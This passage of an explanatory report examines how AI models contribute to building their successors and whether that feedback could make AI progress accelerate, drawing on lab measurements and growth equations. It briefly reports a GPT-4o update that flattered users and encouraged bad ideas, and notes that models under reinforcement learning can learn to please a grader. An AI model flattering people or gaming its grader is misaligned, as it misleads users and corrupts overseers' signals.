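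The results are too noisy to tell whether the video model's smaller losses mean that video protects reasoning. On one reasoning test it led the copy by 5.5 points, but two training runs that began from the same model differed by 11.7. The gains were clearer on visual tests, at 5.1 points for images and 2.9 for video. They appeared within the first 30% of the video training and then levelled off, which suggests that much more video would not bring much larger gains at this model size.

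The best evidence that training on images can improve text reasoning comes from *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two versions of each of four models further training on the same collection of scientific papers. One version was trained on text that software had extracted from the papers, and the other was trained to predict parts of the pages as images. The researchers then gave every version the same final training and tested it on four text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning.

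The version trained on page images outperformed the version trained on extracted text in all 16 comparisons. With Qwen 3.5, for example, the image version scored 79.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the text version scored 76.2%. The model had scored 77.8% before this training, so about half of the gap came from the extracted text making it worse. The images took about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the text.

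This shows that visual training can improve reasoning in text, but the images were pages of equations, tables, diagrams and prose. People made these pages to explain their thinking, and some of the explanation is lost when software extracts only the words. The result fits Levine's view that models learn to reason from the recorded products of human thought, if those products include pictures. It is much weaker support for training on video of streets and kitchens.

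A supporter of the multimodal claim could answer that most of these models are too small. The largest that the researchers trained from scratch had around 13 billion parameters and used fewer than 4 billion on any one token. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that different media compete less as models and datasets grow, and that above some scale they help each other more than they compete. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* raises the possibility that much larger models could use image generation as an internal simulator and reason better as a result. For now that is a hypothesis, and a forecast shouldn't count it as a measured effect.

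### What a lower loss leaves out

Researchers cannot infer a larger multimodal model's abilities from its loss alone, even if a formula predicts that loss exactly. Shukor and colleagues write that how closely loss tracks performance on practical tasks "remains unclear". In their own check, loss and performance did agree. After further training, the mixture-of-experts model averaged 48.2% on questions about images, compared with 47.6% for the early-fusion model and 46.8% for the late-fusion model.

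In other experiments, loss did not reliably predict test performance. In the largest runs in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a model trained on few examples of image generation had a higher image loss than one trained on many (0.272 compared with 0.261). Yet it was better at producing the objects and arrangements described in a prompt, scoring 0.482 on one test compared with 0.467. Zhang and colleagues found that their two versions had similar losses while training on the scientific papers, even though one later did better on every reasoning test.

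One reason is that the loss is an average over everything the model predicts. A comma counts as much as the word that decides whether an argument is valid, and the texture of a carpet can count for more than the cup about to fall on it. So a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting details that no task depends on.

Losses on different media are not comparable. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that the lowest achievable loss is 1.91 for text and 5.67 for images, but those values depend on how they divided each medium into tokens. Loss also falls faster on images than on text as their models grow, but this does not mean that visual understanding is advancing faster than reasoning.

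Forecasting a date for AGI from any of these curves would also require knowing how the loss relates to a model's ability to do the work that people do. The tests in these studies are mostly short questions with known answers. A developer could use ten times the compute, see the loss fall by the expected 11%, and still not know whether the model could complete a project that takes a person a month.

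## How AI models are used to build new models

The flywheel argument assumes that AI models do a useful share of the work of building new ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

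Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted into 378 narrow categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how far AI had automated it. The index, which gives more weight to tasks that take up more human time, therefore relies partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. It doesn't show whether the work gets done faster.

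The steps also vary widely around that average. Models have generally first taken over steps where a computer can check the result. On these steps, models can make thousands of attempts without waiting for a person, and developers can use the same checks to train them.

| Step | What a computer can check | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Whether a model trained on the filtered data scores better on tests | Useful material that the tests don't cover |
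| Grading outputs | Mathematical answers, and code that comes with tests | Whether advice is wise or an essay is good |
| Writing code | Whether the code runs and passes its tests | Whether other engineers can build on it |
| Speeding up low-level software | Running time, and whether the results match the old version's | Rare numerical errors |
| Running experiments | Whether the loss or test score improved | Whether the gain holds in a much larger model |
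| Choosing what to try next | Very little until the experiment is over | Whether another idea would have been a better use of the compute |

### Preparing the training data

Developers collect far more web text than people could read, so they use models to sort it. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B score several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of text. Keeping only the pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens.

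To test the filter, the researchers trained one small model on the filtered text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text. The first scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the second 33%. On a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%. People still chose educational value as the criterion, wrote the scoring instructions and set the cut-off.

Models also write training data, such as the worked mathematics solutions in the data loop and captions for images and video. Pictures on the internet often have short or irrelevant captions, or none at all, so a model trained on them learns little about which words go with which details. For Sora, OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions and used it to caption every video in the training set. OpenAI reported in 2024 that detailed captions made Sora's videos better and closer to what the user requested,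 but it gave no figure for the improvement.

### Grading what a model produces

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt tasks and train it to repeat whatever a grader scores highly. An ordinary program can grade answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, but grading a summary or a piece of advice takes judgement. Human raters used to do this grading, and models increasingly do it now.

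Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI graders in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to write summaries using people's preferences, and another using a language model's preferences. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the AI grader was about as good as people for this task. It was also much cheaper.

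Summaries, however, are short and fairly easy for a person to judge. On harder work, a model may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, so people still have to write the criteria and check samples.

Automated grading also lets agents learn in simulated worlds without a person watching. In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent that acts in video games and other three-dimensional worlds. Google's Gemini model gives the agent a task and estimates how well it did, and the record of the attempt becomes training data for the agent's next version. Google DeepMind tried this with Genie 3 generating the worlds, Gemini setting and grading the tasks, and SIMA 2 learning from its attempts. The tasks, such as finding and using objects, were very different from making a general model better at research.

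Models that can read a screen can practice on ordinary office software. A developer can ask an agent to correct a spreadsheet and then have a program compare the saved file with the right answer. In AI research, vision lets an agent read a chart of a training run or click through a tool built for people, but this is mostly a convenience because researchers already operate most of their software with text commands.

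### Writing the code

Claude writes 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into production. That share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put AI's share of his company's code at 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. Brockman also said that in December 2025, models went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%.

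The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of the work, because when code is easy to produce, people produce code they would not otherwise have bothered with. In October 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a guess that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

Some of the extra code is valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the work would probably not have happened.

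The success rate of coding sessions is more informative than the share of lines. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

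The size of the rise is uncertain because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded and the mix of tasks changed over time. Crashes also suit an agent because it is easy to check whether a crash has stopped. It is harder to check whether other engineers can understand and extend the code. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in this respect in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though opinions differed.

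People still set the goals and review the results, with growing help from models. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on claude.ai.

### Speeding up low-level software

A kernel is a small program that performs a mathematical operation on a chip. Training a model may involve running the same kernel billions of times, so even a small speedup is useful. Improving kernels is also unusually well suited to automation, because a computer can time each new version and check its output against the old version's.

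In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Engineers choose the program and write the tests. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%.

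Amdahl's law again explains the gap between those two numbers. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so for total training time to fall by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These savings matter at Google's scale, and Gemini did help to train its successor. But a 1% saving is tiny compared with the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which is at least twofold by most estimates.

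Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

The starting code in this test left much room for improvement, whereas Google's engineers had already tuned the code that AlphaEvolve worked on. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup in real training. The result does show how quickly models overtook a skilled person at a task with a fixed goal and a reliable score.

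By mid-2026, models were also producing larger savings in working systems. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, rewrote the kernels that run OpenAI's models for customers. This and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving those models by 20%.

Sol also improved its own draft model, a smaller model that predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them all at once. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then launched the training run and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

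Both savings come from running a finished model, not from training a new one. They still help research, because developers constantly run models during research, both as agents and to generate the attempts graded in reinforcement learning. When output takes less compute, the same chips can do more agent work and generate more attempts.

Agents still can't reliably write low-level software, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures from November 2026 that show agents failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. Agents with that failure rate are still very useful if tests can reject the failures with little effort, which is why OpenAI has invested in tools that check the numerical results of Sol's kernels. They are much less useful if an engineer has to read every failed attempt.

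### Running experiments

In a research experiment, someone changes a model's design or training, trains a small version and measures whether it improved. AI agents can now do this by themselves if the goal is clear. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to tune nanochat, a small language model, for about two days. It found around 20 changes that lowered the model's loss, and all of them also worked in a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

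In the same spring, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the more open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

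However, Anthropic's researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those the company sells. Karpathy's changes did transfer, but only from one very small model to another. Developers still have to use scarce compute to find out which discoveries made in small models also work in large ones.

Day-to-day research is messier than either example, and the broadest evidence on it comes from OpenAI, which used a classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.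 Better models may not account for the whole rise, because researchers also learned which tasks were worth delegating.

Agents are especially good at monitoring running experiments. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, according to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen. Researchers also now turn to agents first for technical help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that fewer researchers ask for help in one of the company's main support channels, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions. Researchers can fix a broken experiment straight away instead of waiting hours for a colleague.

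OpenAI's use of its own agents has grown very quickly. The programmer Willison (2026) read from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher used almost none in February, about $150 worth a day in June and roughly $600 worth by late August. By October the median was $2,400 a day. These figures are based on customer prices, so they overstate what the agents cost OpenAI. The agents' running time also rose. In mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and by October the average had reached 5.7 per researcher.

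Willison suspects that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the model was helping with research weeks before the public could use it, and each cycle of using models to build new ones is shorter than the gap between releases suggests.

More agent time does not necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025. Over the six months to July, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

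In July, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it had earlier defined as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. By September, it said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Choosing what to try next

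The researcher's remaining advantage is deciding which experiments to run. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a very small share, while code, technical help and monitoring had all grown. Planning takes few words, so even a small share could matter a great deal. But people at OpenAI set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

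Anthropic tested models' judgement using real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended question, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed a model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

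The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%. With 129 sessions, each percentage could be off by about eight points by chance, but the improvement is probably real.

The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic deliberately picked because the researcher had gone wrong, which favours any alternative, so it does not show that the model has better research judgement than the company's staff. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming all research decisions resemble one of these two sets, the judge would prefer a model with those scores more often than the researchers only if they went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for skilled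 researchers.

A model can still be useful without being better overall. It can offer a second option that the researcher is free to ignore, and the test suggests that these options would often be good when the researcher is about to waste time. It is hard to recognise those moments without knowing how the session ends.

Interviews at OpenAI also suggest that models are beginning to contribute ideas. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. One had "no confidence" that people would stay better than models at coming up with ideas. Yet researchers also criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

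In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation outside the large laboratories, tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. The two strongest models lead Epoch's own capabilities index, so a high benchmark score still doesn't guarantee work that a research organisation would accept.

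### What developers learn from customers

Besides using records of customers' completed tasks to improve models, developers can reward a model for responses that users liked or use real requests as tests.

The loop works best when users react quickly and clearly. The coding tool Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a single key or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company released a version of the model, recorded which suggestions people accepted, trained on those reactions and released the next version. Collecting the data for one round took about two hours or less, because the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

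This gain is real and measured, but it is in one narrow skill. Training on what users like can also make a general model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the ratings had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

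Using real requests as tests carries less risk. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled these replies to estimate how often the model would produce forbidden content. This helps a developer find faults before customers do, but it doesn't by itself make the model more capable.

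It is unclear how much customers' use has contributed to the leading models' abilities, because their developers publish little about it. Cursor's result is a poor guide because a programmer judges a suggested edit in about a second, whereas an agent that works for a day produces one result, which the customer may accept without noticing a mistake. Many business customers also don't allow developers to train on their data.

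The most valuable user feedback for the research loop would come from the laboratories' own staff. When one of them corrects an agent halfway through an experiment, the record shows both the mistake and the expert's correction. Anthropic drew its 129 detours from such records, though in that study it used them to test its models and did not report training on them.

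## When feedback makes progress speed up, and when it fades

Models now do much of the work of building their successors, but progress speeds up only if their help grows faster than the difficulty of further research. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary research for decades, and much of the mathematics people use to study it in AI comes from their work.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how quickly researchers add to the existing stock of ideas. In the notation of Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it is

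dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt for how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponents λ and β (lambda and beta) describe two effects that slow research.

λ measures crowding, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to spend time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many.

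β measures fishing-out. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. The effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If the developer adds no researchers, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate when β is 1 and cuts it by 29% when β is 0.5.

A staff of fixed size therefore makes progress at a falling percentage rate. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L equals λ/β. The ratio can therefore be estimated from the two growth rates. From 1948 to 2014, research effort (L) in the United States grew by 5.15% a year, while productivity (A), meaning what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil,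 Besiroglu and Ho divide the second rate by the first to get a ratio of about 0.27. At that ratio, each doubling of research effort went with a rise in productivity of about 20%.

### When AI does all the research

If AI does all the research, L no longer depends on how many people a developer can hire. It depends on how many copies of a model the developer's chips can run, which is the computing power C multiplied by efficiency. When a new method halves the computing power that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Replacing L with C × A gives

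dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, the pace of progress depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. If the exponent is less than 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress fades. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is more than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. The exponent is more than 1 when λ is larger than β, or λ/β > 1. In that case, each doubling of efficiency increases the effectiveness of the research workforce (by a factor of 2^λ) more than it increases the difficulty of further progress (by a factor of 2^β).

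The research organisation Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a small example. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after another doubling. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers each new doubling takes. The table assumes no crowding, so λ is 1.

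| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 | Growth fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | Growth is steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | 1.42 | Growth accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Growth accelerates in the bottom row because the workforce doubles each time, while the number of papers needed rises by only 50%.

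### Estimates of the ratio

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown to find out which row resembles AI. The evidence closest to modern AI came from image recognition, where Epoch AI had estimated the ratio at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives 4.

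Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. The data left out gains from fine-tuning and from the software that developers build around a model, as well as entirely new abilities. They thought that each of these two omissions might justify doubling the ratio, and arrived at a range of roughly 1 to 4. However, all the historical gains came while researchers had growing computing power for experiments, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

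Counted in doublings, the threshold of 1 is exactly in the middle of that range, so the range gives little indication of whether progress would speed up or fade. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* similarly puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

The evidence may be weaker than even this wide range suggests, because a count of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, and because any two steadily growing quantities will yield a ratio, whether or not one causes the other. When Erdil and colleagues analysed the American productivity data, they could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that extra research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 67 years of data were worth only about three for separating λ from β.

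The image recognition figure also measures the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the cost of using one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the mismatch and reply that developers can use cheaper training to build larger and more capable models.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the equation itself. If λ is constant, the equation implies that a developer can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. Only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any given time, though better tools for dividing and recombining the work raise that limit.

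In Trammell's model, the usual result holds if those tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they lag far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep climbing. A historical ratio below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 would not be enough to predict one.

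Progress that fades can still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two, simply because there would be so many more researchers. If the first doubling takes a month and the ratio is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If the ratio is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth takes less than five days. For a forecast that covers only a year or two, the size of the initial jump could matter as much as whether progress then speeds up or fades.

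### When people and models share the work

The calculation so far includes only more copies of an equally able researcher, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It also assumes that AI can already do all the research. At present, people and models share the work, and models help more mainly because they have become more capable. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that covers this situation.

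Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, with all else equal. If 1% more researchers speed up discovery by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Jones's λ is an elasticity of this kind.

Imagine that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Models become more capable, and more capable models add to research effort, which here means the combined work of people, AI agents and experiment compute. The extra effort then leads to further gains in efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the gain that comes back is larger than the original 1%, which requires

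return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity. The return to research, λ/β in Jones's notation, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If AI did all the research, and 1% more efficiency meant 1% more AI researchers, the other two terms would multiply to 1. The condition would then reduce to the earlier one, that λ/β must be more than 1.

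Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that research staff and experiment compute have grown at about the same rate.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about the same number of points each time training compute doubles. So that capability can grow in percentage terms, they define it as e^ECI, which means each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. This choice of scale does not affect the final result. Epoch's data then give an elasticity of capability to efficiency of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

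The remaining term is how strongly research effort responds to capability, which nobody has measured well. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that one extra ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of roughly 15% nearly double research effort, which is the increase needed to double efficiency again at the same growth rate when the return to research is 1.

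Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. It is hard to tell whether a single upgrade did that, so Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If uplift has since reached fourfold, as Anthropic's engineers estimated in a company survey, each of the 16 points added about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

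On these numbers, the loop has a bit less than 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required around tenfold uplift over the same 16 points.

### How far to trust the 15%

The calibration is deliberately rough. It combines people, AI agents and experiment compute into a single quantity, so that human researchers' track record can be used to predict the effect of adding AI. It also assumes that efficiency has been growing steadily, and that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. The last assumption is doubtful because some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

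The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their uplift. Even a true fourfold uplift in people's work would raise total research effort less than fourfold, since faster engineers don't add experiment compute.

The threshold could be above or below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from about 2.5-fold a year for initial training at the largest scales to tenfold a year when they count every kind of improvement. If research inputs triple each year, 2.5-fold growth would imply a return to research of 0.83 and a threshold of 18%. Tenfold growth would imply a return of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, in which case the 9% would already be enough.

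Recent spending pushes in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, developers are getting less progress for each unit of effort, and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because they don't know what share of the budget it represents, though they suspect it is still small.

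They do expect later ECI points to contribute more. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models could hardly help with research. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. For example, if the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold uplift, each recent point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. There is no evidence that the gains followed that pattern, but the 9% average is consistent with it. The calculation is therefore better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 taken together than about the latest models.

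### Spurts

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Models help more with some parts of research than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts".

Amdahl's law sets a limit here too. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the compute, overall efficiency can at most double, however much that process improves. While efficiency rises toward that limit, a developer might well see each improvement arrive faster than the last.

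A spurt of progress can also end because there is nothing left to improve. A kernel that already reaches half of a chip's maximum performance can at most double in speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts in running finished models efficiently than in designing new architectures, because models help most where results are easy to check.

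The condition above leaves out the money loop, which could keep a spurt going. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include it in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, along with the ways research in one industry helps research in another. They find that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops outweighs diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years.

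Forethought is also more optimistic about the loops that involve hardware. It estimates a chance of about 65% that AI improving chip technology would sustain acceleration by itself, and about 80% for AI expanding chip production. But if each turn of a loop takes years, the loop can be strong enough to accelerate without end and still have little effect on when AGI arrives.

### How short each turn can get

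In the bottom row of the earlier table, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times in months, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, add up to 8, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. Every version of Jones's equation with an exponent above 1 has a date by which efficiency passes every finite level, which mathematicians call a singularity. Researchers generally take this to mean that something outside the equation will limit growth first, but Ord argues that most of these models themselves make a singularity look too easy to reach.

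The equations treat research as continuous, so an improvement starts helping with the next one instantly. In practice, a developer has to work out the improvement, train a model with it, test that model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one full turn of this loop the "generation time". If it never falls below a month, at most 12 turns fit into a year. Each turn makes a finite improvement, so the year's total is also finite, however large each improvement is.

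Growth can reach infinity only if the turns keep getting shorter. Ord takes a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI researchers running on those computers did the work of making them faster, each doubling would halve the time needed for the next. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

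Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The requirement on improvements is fairly easy to meet, because adding the same fixed amount in every generation is enough. Meeting the time requirement is harder, because it isn't enough for generation times to shrink towards zero. Times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do this, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each generation improves on the last.

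Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the software around it, but they improve such a small part of the system that the gains would soon run out. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

Eth and Davidson had concluded that long training runs would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. A developer can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. With a 30-fold gain, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Ord replies that training time must eventually reach a minimum.

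### What Ord's theorem leaves open

A minimum generation time prevents speed from becoming infinite but still allows very fast growth. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. Computer speed is still finite at the four-year mark, but by then it is doubling four times a year, a 16-fold increase every year.

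Growth can also speed up indefinitely while the generation time stays the same. If each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the total gain after two years is more than 32,000-fold. If this pattern continues, efficiency grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at all times. Ord thinks that this kind of growth, which most earlier models left out, is much more likely than growth towards a singularity.

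In one plausible course that Ord sketches, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales as AI takes over research, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it approaches some limit on what the methods or hardware allow. The acceleration would be temporary, and it could happen before, during or after the arrival of AGI.

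Even without acceleration, the loop could change a forecast considerably. If AI made research ten times as fast and did nothing more, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Someone who expected AGI after ten more years of human research would have to expect it after one. Ord treats such a speed-up as dangerous in itself. Forecasters need to know how large the speed-up would be, which the theorem does not determine.

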